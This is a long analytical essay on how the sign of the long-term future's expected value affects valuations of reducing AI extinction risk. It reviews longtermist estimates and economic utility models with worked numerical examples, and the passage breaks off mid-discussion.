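# Uncertainty about whether the long-term future is good, and what it does to valuations of AI extinction risk

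## Where the sign of the future enters a valuation

Philosophers, economists and funders have tried to estimate the value of reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction. These estimates count the eight billion people who would die, and many also count everyone who would have lived later. Because humanity could last a very long time, those later lives usually make up nearly all of the total. Counting them as a gain assumes that they would be good on the whole. If the long-term future (everything from about a century ahead to the end of the civilisation that descends from present humanity) holds more suffering than wellbeing, the largest term in the estimate is negative.

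The sign of the future is whether the expected total value of the long-term future, given human survival, is positive or negative. Two people can agree on how likely AI is to kill everyone and still disagree about the sign. One will then think that preventing extinction is about the best thing anyone could do, while the other doubts that it helps at all.

### The concepts behind the estimates

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A measure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives saves a thousand lives in expectation, though it will almost certainly save none. Estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk nearly always multiply a small change in probability by an enormous stake in the same way.

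What is at stake depends on a moral theory. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, assumes the usual one, the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of the welfare in it. Welfare here means how well sentient beings' lives go for them, including pleasure and pain, the satisfaction of preferences and more complex goods, and it is not discounted for those who live far in the future. An extra happy life therefore makes the world better, and an extra miserable life makes it worse. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, the interests of people who already exist are what matter, and the welfare of the unborn, good or bad, may count for little or nothing.

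Longtermism is the view that people should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of people's actions today. Neither version settles whether survival is good, since someone who expects a terrible future has as much reason to care about it as someone who expects a wonderful one.

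Extinction, existential catastrophe and AI takeover are different kinds of event. Extinction is the end of humanity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that if humans evolved into another species, or if AI replaced them, that need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and capacity for welfare that make human survival matter. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Her non-extinction examples include a world dictatorship that technology makes permanent, and a nuclear war that leaves a small population living permanently at subsistence level. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the future against human wishes, whether or not humans die.

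Public discussion often fails to distinguish between these. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both give a 20% probability of doom may therefore mean different events, which can differ greatly in value. An AI takeover need not leave the world empty. In the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill describe, a ruling AI might settle other star systems and run a vast workforce of AIs, whose welfare could matter morally.

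The sign of the future also affects which events count as existential catastrophes. Greaves proposes, roughly, that an event qualifies if it lowers the expected value of humanity's future by more than some large fraction, say 90%, of what immediate and painless extinction would take away. This works well if the future is worth +100 in expectation, because the threshold is then a loss of 90. But if the future is worth −100, extinction is a loss of −100 and the threshold is a loss of −90. An event that changes nothing then qualifies, because zero is more than −90, while extinction does not. Greaves assumes for simplicity that early extinction would be enormously bad, but notes that this is controversial and that anyone who rejects it will need another benchmark.

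### The valuation

Let *p* be the probability that humanity dies out. The expected value of everything that follows is

(1 − *p*) × (value with survival) + *p* × (value with extinction).

Lower *p* a little, hold both values fixed, and the total changes by

(cut in extinction probability) × (value with survival − value with extinction).

The bracketed term in this valuation is what Greaves calls the value of the future of humanity, meaning the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because it is a difference, it excludes whatever would happen anyway, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses a more compact version, which multiplies the chance of surviving by the value of the future given survival and counts both extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as worth roughly zero. Raising the chance of survival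 is then a gain only if the value of the future given survival is positive, a condition MacAskill states openly but other writers often leave unsaid.

The probability of AI extinction became a mass public topic in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a debate about that probability, not about the value of the future that it is multiplied by.

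The value with survival has two parts. People alive now would live out their lives, and there would be a long-term future. Hardly anyone disputes that the remaining lives of present people are worth preserving. The long-term future is harder to evaluate, and *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) separates two claims about it that are usually made together: that its expected value is very large, and that its expected value is positive. Evidence for the size of the future, such as how long the Earth will stay habitable or how many people it can feed, does not establish the sign, though a larger future makes a mistake about the sign more serious.

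### A worked example

If eight billion people each have 50 years left to live, they have 4×10^11 life-years in total, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. Fifty is a round number. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 40, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73.

The example assumes that the long-term future contains 10^16 life-years. This corresponds to the smallest scenario in a table by Greaves and MacAskill, in which humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with 10^10 lives in each century. That makes 10^14 lives, or 10^16 life-years at roughly a hundred years per life. (The total includes people born during the coming century, who make up about one part in ten thousand.) The example is small by the standards of this literature.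 The same table runs up to 10^45 lives, for a civilisation of digital minds (computer systems with experiences or welfare of their own) across the Milky Way.

Let *m* be the average net welfare of a life-year in that future. A value of 1 means a year as good as an ordinary year for someone alive today, 0 means a neutral year, and −1 means a year as bad as today's ordinary year is good. Any figure for *m* depends on a judgement about how much happiness balances a given amount of suffering. For now, suppose that nothing of value or disvalue follows extinction.

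A cut in extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand, is then worth

0.001 × (4×10^11 + *m* × 10^16) = 4×10^8 + *m* × 10^13 life-years.

| *m* | People alive now | Long-term future | Total, in life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +4×10^8 | +5×10^12 | about +5×10^12 |
| 0 | +4×10^8 | 0 | +4×10^8 |
| −0.00004 | +4×10^8 | −4×10^8 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +4×10^8 | −5×10^12 | about −5×10^12 |

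If *m* is 0.5, the long-term future contributes 12,500 times as much as everyone now alive. If *m* is zero, it contributes nothing, which leaves 400 million life-years, equal to the remaining lives of eight million people. *Axiological Cluelessness* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument: if the long-term future has an expected value of zero, the value of reducing the risk is very roughly the number of people who would die multiplied by the size of the reduction.

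Even after that steep fall, the cut in risk still has value. The United States government puts the value of a statistical life at around $10 million. This is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. MacAskill calculates from this figure, without counting future generations, that Americans alone would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country.

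When *m* is −0.5, reducing the risk does net harm, as large as the benefit was at +0.5. The benefit to present lives is tiny by comparison.

The break-even point is *m* = −0.00004, where the good of saving present people exactly offsets a bad future. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so this describes a future whose average year is neutral except for a loss equal to the value of about 21 minutes of ordinary present-day life. If the future is any worse than that, the total is negative. The break-even is so close to zero because the future in the example is 25,000 times the size of the present, and no reasonable adjustment to the present side moves it far. Using Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life instead of 50 moves it to −0.000032. He also considers a world in which AI-driven medicine raises remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years, and if every living person got all of those years,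 the break-even would still be only about −0.001. A bigger future moves it even closer to zero. On the main estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, 10^24 future lives, it is about −4×10^-15.

For anyone who accepts the total view, expects a long future and uses expected value to guide action, the valuation in practice has the same sign as *m*. Bostrom's paper deliberately counts only existing people, and asks when launching superintelligent AI at once would lengthen their lives compared with never launching it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without the launch and a chance at 1,400 with it, so launching gives them a longer expected life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. The value of *m* doesn't affect that result, because the model leaves out future generations.

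*m* is an expected value, so it need not match the quality of any future we expect to see. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the future averages 0.5 and a one-in-four chance that it averages −0.5. Then *m* is 0.25, and the cut in risk is worth about 2.5×10^12 life-years, even though neither possible future averages 0.25. This calculation works only if both futures contain the same number of life-years. If the bad future contained five times as many as the good one, it would outweigh it (0.25 × 5 = 1.25, against 0.75) despite being less likely. Being fairly confident that the future will be good is therefore not enough to make the expected total positive.

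### Three questions that get confused

Disputes about whether to reduce extinction risk tend to mix up three questions, each of which concerns a different part of the valuation.

The question about *m* is whether the future is good, and this is mostly what people mean when they call themselves optimists or pessimists about the long term.

The value of preventing extinction depends on the difference between the human future and what would follow extinction. The example set the value of what follows at zero, but another species, extraterrestrials or the AI that caused the extinction might replace humanity. Suppose *m* is −0.5 and the replacement would fill the same 10^16 life-years at an average of −0.8. The human future is then bad but better than the replacement by 0.3 per life-year, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 3×10^12 life-years. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use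 this reasoning to argue that some pessimists should favour human survival. It can also give optimists a reason not to favour it, because a human future averaging 0.5 is a loss if it displaces one averaging 0.6.

The example stipulated the first factor, the cut in probability, but a real policy might not lower the risk at all. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses in AI development could do more harm than good. One cost of waiting he lists is that the world could become more dangerous just as AI nears general human-level ability, for instance because such systems make it easier to produce new biological weapons or help to set off a major war. If a policy backfires in this way, the first factor is negative. If *m* is also negative, the product is positive, so a pessimist could count a botched safety policy as a success. A claim that a policy has positive expected value is therefore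 hard to interpret without knowing the sign of each factor.

Real policies also change more than the probability of extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a button that reduces extinction risk and has no other effect. With such a button, only the questions about the future and its replacement would matter. Actual efforts may also promote cooperation between countries, or prevent lesser catastrophes that would leave the survivors with worse institutions and values, and so can change *m* itself. These side effects may matter more than the reduction in risk. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, a policy that raised *m* by just 0.001 would add 9×10^12 life-years' worth of welfare. That is more than the gain from the 0.1-point cut in risk with *m* at 0.5, and it would be a gain whether the future was going to be good or bad.

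## How longtermist estimates come to assume a good future

In the worked example, the sign of the valuation depended on *m*, the average welfare of a future life-year. Few published estimates include such a term. Most multiply a reduction in risk by a number of lives or years. The judgement that those lives are good may enter through the choice of what to count, a stated premise about average welfare, the range of outcomes a model allows, or the definition of the catastrophe.

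### Counting lives and years

Both supporters and critics of this literature quote an estimate from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, which gives 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is then worth at least 10^8 lives. His largest estimate, for a future of minds running on computers across the reachable universe, is 10^54 life-years, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

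Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, counts years of civilisation. He puts humanity's expected lifespan at 10 billion years, so lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years.

A count of lives or years can't be negative. It measures value only if each life or year is a gain, and the count itself is no evidence of that. In outline, Beckstead argues directly from the premise that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years to the claim that the expected value of the future is astronomically great, but length alone doesn't support that conclusion. He is more guarded elsewhere, asking in the title of one subsection how valuable the far future is "assuming it goes well", and using "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have.

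Less formal estimates also come to assume a good future. The Cold Takes blog post *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* asks whether preventing extinction is like saving 8 billion lives (everyone alive now), 80 billion (the next ten generations) or 625 quadrillion (one estimate of everyone who could ever be born). Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, commonly accept that letting an extra person live a good life is about as valuable as preventing a premature death. Multiplying that value by the number of future lives assumes that those lives will be good, which is easy to miss.

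A family of models that goes back to the philosopher Toby Ord, and that Adamczewski and Thorstad developed with him, counts periods of history. In each period humanity either dies out or survives and adds that period's value to a running total. The expected value of the world is therefore

sum over all periods *t* of (probability of surviving to *t*) × *v*(*t*),

where *v*(*t*) is the value of period *t*. A later extension works in years and covers twenty combinations of risk and growth. In all of them *v*(*t*) is positive and either stays level or rises. Paths with negative value appear only in a list of possible further work.

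One example in the extension covers 10,000 years and puts the risk of extinction at 0.22% a year for the first century, or about 20% in total, and at 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about 28.6 years of the world at its present value. The formula also works with negative values. If every year after the first century were as bad as the present year is good, the same action would be worth about −28 years.

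### What a stated premise has to cover

Greaves and MacAskill explicitly assume that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare", and infer that on the total view early extinction would be astronomically bad. Bostrom also supposes that the lives of persons usually have some significant positive value. *Axiological Cluelessness* describes his assumption as implicit. It is implicit in the passage with the headline number, but Bostrom states it a section earlier in the same paper.

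One of Greaves and MacAskill's examples shows how much their valuation depends on the premise that future lives have positive welfare on average. They take the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next hundred years to be about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce that risk by 1% of its size. With 10^24 future lives at stake, each $100 adds about 200 million lives in expectation. This number is the same whether those lives are good or bad. If they are good on average, as the premise holds, the benefit is far larger than the 0.025 lives that $100 of bed nets would save. Someone who expected the average future life to be bad could accept every number and conclude that each $100 adds about 200 million such lives in expectation.

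The premise also has to hold in conditions very unlike today's. Greaves and MacAskill point out that the largest scenario with any non-zero probability tends to determine the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes at least 10^32 lives, compared with 10^14 from the Earthbound scenario. Most of the people the premise covers would therefore live around other stars, and many might be digital, since Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants of comparable moral status as human. *Axiological Cluelessness* objects that average welfare would have to stay positive for 100 million years or more, and that the estimate leaves out animals and other beings whose welfare matters. Average welfare among human descendants could be positive while total welfare across all sentient beings was negative.

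### Models with no outcome below zero

Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, sketches the value of the future as a loguniform distribution from 1 to 10^40 human lives. This gives every tenfold range the same probability, so a future worth between 1 and 10 lives is as likely as one worth between 10^39 and 10^40. The average is about 10^38 lives, nearly all of it from the top of the range. Because negative numbers have no logarithm, a loguniform distribution can't include futures that are worse than nothing.

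Grilo uses the distribution to argue about how valuable it is to reduce near-term extinction risk, and doesn't offer it as his best guess. He thinks reducing that risk mostly shifts probability to futures only slightly better than extinction, and barely raises the chance of astronomically valuable ones. He leaves out wild animals because he is very uncertain whether their lives are positive or negative. That is reasonable in an illustration, but it removes one of the main sources of doubt about whether the future will be good.

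In a comment on the post, Fin Moorhouse considers a smooth distribution of the future's value that extends below zero. Preventing extinction might then move probability from futures worth about nothing to both better and worse ones. He says anyone who favours prevention would need to explain why that is good. That explanation isn't needed if the distribution stops at zero, because probability can then only move to better futures.

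Assuming that the future has only two likely outcomes can also build in a good future. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines what it calls Dichotomy, the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some specific, very high value. On this view, the only way to do good is to shift probability from the near-zero future to the high-value one. The paper treats Dichotomy as the main defence of concentrating on existential risk. If Dichotomy is true, terrible futures have almost no probability, so survival is good in expectation unless the high-value future is also very unlikely.

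### Catastrophe as the loss of something desirable

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for "desirable future development". He says existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, though the word "desirable" could suggest that they are. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that would be relatively benign, and one existential catastrophe might, for instance, prevent a worse one.

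The definition also has a less obvious effect through Maxipok, the rule of thumb Bostrom builds on it: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, permanent mass suffering and extinction are both failures, and neither is ranked as worse. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and a policy cuts its probability by one percentage point, with half of that going to an OK future worth +1 and half to a terrible one worth −2. Maxipok favours the policy because the probability of an OK outcome rises by half a point, yet expected value falls by 0.005. Bostrom offers the rule only as a first guide, not as a principle of absolute validity, but even as a guide it works only where very bad futures are rare or policies don't make them more likely.

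*The Basic Case for Better Futures* is a supplement to MacAskill's *Better Futures*, and Forethought published both. It also starts from a definition of catastrophe, in this case an event that leaves the future worth almost nothing. The table compares its model with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Unit | Headline number | Source of the positive sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human lives | 10^16 lives at stake; a 10^-8 cut in risk is worth 10^8 | Stated supposition, not argued for at length |
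| Beckstead | Years of civilisation | A one-in-a-million cut in risk adds 10,000 years | Silent in the outline argument; "assuming it goes well" in a later title |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Future lives | 10^24 (main), 10^18 (low), 10^14 (restricted) | Stated premise, which they later relax |
| Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad's model, as extended | Years at the world's present value | About 28.6 years for halving the risk for five years | Positive value in every scenario; negative paths left to later work |
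| Grilo | Human lives | Range from 1 to 10^40, average about 10^38 | Built into the distribution |
| Forethought | Share of the value of a best feasible future | Surviving 0.65 to 0.99, Flourishing 0.01 to 0.5 | Stated assumption |

None of the six derives the sign of the future's value from evidence about what future lives will be like. The closest thing to an argument is Bostrom's remark that future lives could be considerably better than today's, because technological and moral progress could partly overcome disease, poverty, injustice and biological limits.

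### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's model shows unusually clearly how valuations depend on whether the future's value is positive or negative. It defines value as the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. The extinction of all such life has value 0, and a best feasible future has value 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of one's probability distribution over how good the future will be, so there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a better one.

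The derivation first sets aside effects before 2100, on the longtermist view that the best action must be near-best for the period after 2100. The expected value of that period has one term for survival and one for non-survival, like the valuation behind the worked example. A future without survival is worth 0, so only the survival term remains.

If nearly all value lies in the very distant future, a civilisation that survives this century but dies out fairly soon afterwards contributes almost nothing. The model therefore also multiplies by the chance of surviving later centuries. It assumes that nobody today can change that chance, so the chance is the same for every option and doesn't affect which one is best.

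The last step loosens the meaning of survival. A takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely to be worth exactly 0, so a strict definition would count most takeovers as survival. Forethought instead counts a future as a failure to survive if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. What remains is

value of the future ≈ *S* × *F*.

*S*, or Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century that makes a future of near-zero value almost certain. *F*, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives this century and later ones.

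A small increase in *S* adds value equal to *F* times that increase, and a small increase in *F* adds value equal to *S* times that increase. Forethought assumes that *F* is currently positive, which makes a higher *S* a gain. The first row below uses one of Forethought's pairs of values, and the other two rows change only *F*.

| *S* | *F* | Value of the future | Gain from raising *S* by one percentage point | Gain from raising *F* by one percentage point |
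|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | +0.0005 | +0.0095 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0095 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.0475 | −0.0005 | +0.0095 |

When *F* is −0.05, any increase in the chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future, and removing the remaining 5% risk would lower it by 0.0025. The last column doesn't change, because *S* is a probability and can't be negative.

MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures, which leaves *F* low enough that a modest chance of very bad futures could make it negative. Suppose that nine surviving futures in ten average 0.1, and that the tenth is as bad as a best feasible future is good. Then *F* is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1, or −0.01. If the bad tenth averages −0.5 instead, *F* is +0.04. A one-in-ten chance of a future worth −1 is a pessimistic assumption, given that the model assigns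 only a one-in-ten-thousand chance to anything better than +1. But if *F* is 0.01, the lowest value Forethought considers reasonable, moving just 1% of surviving futures from an average of 0.01 to −1 would bring it just below zero.

Oddly, a future of mass suffering also counts as survival, because its value is far from zero, and all the harm shows up as a lower *F*. MacAskill accepts this classification, saying that s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) affect Flourishing and not Survival. Forethought describes a similar case, in which an AI spreads worthless structures through space and displaces aliens who would have used the room well. That future would be very negative, and so would technically count as survival. To avoid this, Forethought suggests measuring value from a baseline in which non-sentient AIs with a worthless goal take over and spread. Valueless takeovers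 then no longer count as survival, but futures full of suffering still do.

### Why the assumption is so common

Longtermist writers give fairly modest reasons for assuming a good future, and one is simplicity. Bostrom says that he could relax his assumptions but will confine himself to the simplest case, and Greaves and MacAskill call their starting assumptions about value plausible but controversial. Simplicity is a good reason to ignore details that affect only the size of an answer. For example, Grilo noticed that Bostrom, in a calculation using 10^52 lives, gives a benefit as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives when it should be 10^21 times. Correcting this error, a factor of ten billion, does not change his conclusion. If the future's value were negative, however, the conclusion would reverse, so a simplifying assumption about the sign needs more support than one about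 the size.

Bostrom also argues for preserving humanity even if people are confused about what is valuable. A wiser and more capable humanity would be better placed to recognise good outcomes and steer towards them, so it makes sense to keep that possibility open. This gives survival some value under uncertainty, provided that later generations become wiser and act on what they learn.

MacAskill gives three reasons for working to bring about good futures rather than prevent bad ones, though he says he is far from certain. After allowing for moral uncertainty, he gives suffering around 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. Only the weight and the frequency bear on whether *F* is positive, and the comparison of frequencies doesn't settle it, because a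 missed chance to create something good leaves the total lower than it could have been but doesn't offset any suffering that occurs.

Greaves and MacAskill have less need to defend the premise that the future will be good in expectation, because they don't think their main thesis depends on it. They concede that if civilisation's survival would be bad in expectation, reducing extinction risk would no longer be good. Their case for influencing the far future then rests on AI systems that could lock in the course of a civilisation that would survive whichever course it took.

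Another explanation, suggested in *Axiological Cluelessness*, is that authors used lifespan and population as proxies for value and overlooked whether the lives would be worth living. The paper then builds a case for optimism on historical trends such as longer lives, fewer child deaths and a widening circle of moral concern. This is a critic's reconstruction of why the assumption seems plausible, and the argument doesn't appear in the estimates themselves, apart from Bostrom's brief mention of progress.

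Grilo wonders whether people believe that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable because of psychological biases, such as deference to authority, binary thinking, and insensitivity to very large or very small numbers. He also blames a shortage of empirical evidence and detailed models. He is questioning the size of the value, not whether it is positive, but binary thinking might also explain why people assume it is positive, since someone who pictures the future as either empty or wonderful will leave out the terrible cases. Grilo has no direct evidence about how anyone came to hold these views, so his diagnosis is a guess.

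Some critics of the estimates also do not question whether the future's value is positive. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adopts a broadly total view because many consider it the most charitable to people who want to reduce existential risk. His objections, including one about the other risks humanity would still face, lower the value of risk reduction but don't make it negative. At the start he lists further ways to resist the estimates: doubts about whether creating happy people matters, aversion to risk and ambiguity, discounting of future welfare, and duties to people alive now. He does not list the possibility that future lives are bad on average. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates, which he reworks, also count future life-years as benefits.

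### Which estimates survive a change of sign

If the average future life is as bad as these authors assume it is good, Bostrom's 10^8 lives, Beckstead's 10,000 years, and the extra lives from Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic spending all become losses as large as the estimated gains. As in the worked example, the benefit to people alive today is far too small to offset these losses.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the value of AI safety spending assumes that every averted catastrophe saves 10^24 good lives. They suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. This cuts existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 is worth a trillion lives on their main estimate. Their argument for steering a civilisation that will exist anyway would still hold if the future were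 bad overall, but this figure would not. The benefit would then be the difference between a better and a worse version of that future, which they don't estimate.

Beckstead's main thesis also holds up better than his headline figure. He argues that the general path along which humanity's descendants develop matters most, and concludes that people should focus on trajectory changes (lasting changes in how well the future goes) instead of on minimising existential risk. That advice doesn't require the starting path to be good, and neither does the gain from raising Flourishing in Forethought's model. But finding something that works is hard, and Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving.

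Grilo's argument would also reduce how much uncertainty about the long-term future affects the value of averting extinction. If averting extinction hardly changes the probability of an astronomically large future, it also hardly changes the probability of an astronomically bad one. Its value would then come mostly from its effect on the near future, where the lives of present people make up much more of the total. But Grilo's claim about probabilities can be challenged with Moorhouse's comparison of humanity to a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way out is a dangerous week on a raft. Surviving that week would give the person decades of life, not just a few more days. If humanity is in that position, preventing extinction does make a very long future more likely, and whether that future is good or bad matters as much as before.

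Bostrom mentions several reasons for survival that don't depend on adding up welfare. Extinction would frustrate many strong preferences, end a project that generations have shared, and might violate a duty to pass on what earlier people left. Someone who expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness could still find these reasons persuasive. But they aren't quantified, so they can't support the claim that a 10^-8 reduction in extinction risk is worth a hundred million lives.

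## How economic models of AI risk set the value of survival

The longtermist estimates assume that future lives are good. Economists who model AI risk build the same judgement into a utility function, the formula that converts a person's consumption into how well their life goes. Economists can't tell from consumption figures whether a life is better than no life at all, so they have to choose the consumption level at which the two are equal. That choice determines whether survival has positive or negative value in the model.

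### The zero point of utility

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth from AI. He gives each person a yearly utility of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (If γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes log c.) Being dead has a utility of zero. This is a free choice, since any other number would do, but once death sits at zero it matters a great deal how far above it life sits. When γ is greater than 1, the second term is negative at every level of consumption. With γ at 2, for example, it is −1/c. Without the constant ū, even the richest person in the model would be better off dead, and Jones adds it to prevent that. The constant is also a ceiling when γ is greater than 1, because even infinite consumption can't lift utility above ū.

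He sets ū using the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times average consumption of $40,000. If consumption is measured in multiples of that average, ū must be 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3.

The calibration also implies that, in the model, people not yet born will have good lives. In the fuller version of the model, people are born at a constant rate, and social welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive at each date. Future people have the same utility function as people today, and consumption per person grows by 2% a year even without AI. Every future person is therefore better off than today's average American, whose life the calibration already counts as good. The only evidence for this is what present-day Americans give up for small cuts in their own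 risk of death.

The formula allows bad lives, but only for people poorer than anyone in the model. A year of life is neither good nor bad at consumption of about $5,700 when γ is 2, about $11,000 when γ is 3, and about $100 with log utility. Jones mentions that American living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which are not far above what most people in history had. At a fiftieth of American consumption and with γ at 2, yearly utility is 7 − 50 = −43, about seven times as bad as an average American year is good. Taken literally, this means most people who ever lived would have been better off dead. With log utility, yearly utility for the same people is positive, at about 2.

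The −43 comes from a curve that passes through one American average and whose shape far below that point is a mathematical convenience, so it shouldn't be treated as a finding about poor people. Jones gives a reason why a year of life should be worth at least that year's consumption, but when γ is 2, his formula violates this condition at consumption below about $11,400. These models also apply the formula to a future at least as far above the American average as the least developed countries are below it, where it is no better tested.

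### Moving the constant

In the table, γ stays at 2 and only ū changes. The top row is the published calibration. The last column uses a formula from the same paper to calculate the highest extinction risk worth taking to get an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives.

| ū | Implied value of an American life | Consumption at which a year is neutral | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
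|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about $10 million | $5,700 | 7% |
| 4 | about $5 million | $10,000 | 12.5% |
| 2 | about $1.6 million | $20,000 | 25% |
| 1 | zero | $40,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | below zero | $80,000 | 100% |

At a constant of 1, this year of life is worth nothing to the average American, though growth will make later years worth living. At 0.5, present lives are bad, but later ones are good enough that the discounted total without AI is exactly zero. Society should then accept any gamble on AI short of certain extinction, because extinction would be no worse than carrying on without AI. With an even lower constant, extinction would be better than carrying on without AI.

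People pay for safety, which is good evidence that the bottom two rows don't describe Americans now. This evidence can't rule out those rows for people a thousand years from now, because nobody has observed what those people would pay to stay alive.

Jones's results on medicine depend just as much on whether future lives are good. With γ at 2 and AI raising growth to 10% a year, the acceptable extinction risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. When he discounts the future very little and AI brings infinite consumption, it exceeds 90%, because longer lives mean more people are alive at any time and each adds to total welfare. If those lives were bad, the same medical progress would count as a harm.

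### Counting only people now alive

Economic models can avoid the question of whether the long-term future is good by leaving out future generations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) does this in its main calculation. A representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending, which lowers a one-off risk of extinction about ten years away. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

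How much society should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk, of which spending can remove at most half, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Since all these inputs are guesses, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65.1% of them, and the average optimal spending was 8.1%. In 33.1%, the best policy was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

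Jones sets the value of future generations at zero, so doubts about the distant future don't affect this result, just as they don't affect Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. Someone who expects the long-term future to be dreadful can accept the whole calculation if they agree that the long-term future should not affect the decision.

The result depends heavily on that proviso. In one variant, Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. The benefit triples, and the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If that generation's lives were instead as bad as he assumes they are good, they would subtract twice the value of present lives, making the benefit negative and the best level of spending zero. The result therefore holds for people who give the future no weight or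 think its expected value is zero, but not for anyone who expects a bad future and cares about it even modestly.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a similar estimate for donors. He multiplied 7.6 billion people by an average of 32.5 remaining years to get 247 billion life-years. He then assumed that the risk of extinction over the century was 1%, and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by 1% in relative terms. The mean cost was $9,200 per life-year saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. This is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much extra healthcare spending in rich countries, so reducing extinction risk need not be a poor use of money for someone who rejects the total view.

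A commenter on Lewis's post observes, however, that most defenders of person-affecting views prefer an asymmetric version, on which future bad lives count against an outcome but future good lives don't count in its favor. On that version, survival would add only harm after the present generation, so its overall value could again be positive or negative.

### An endless stream of positive utility

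Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do count the future. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two worlds. In one, humans stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. In the other, AI takes over and consumption grows by 30% a year, unless the AI turns out to be misaligned and everyone dies at once. Yearly utility is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1−θ),

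where θ plays the role of γ above and C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Death again has a utility of zero. There is no constant to calibrate, because the neutral point is fixed at bare subsistence and nobody ever falls below it. Growiec and Prettner call non-negative utility "essential" to the exercise.

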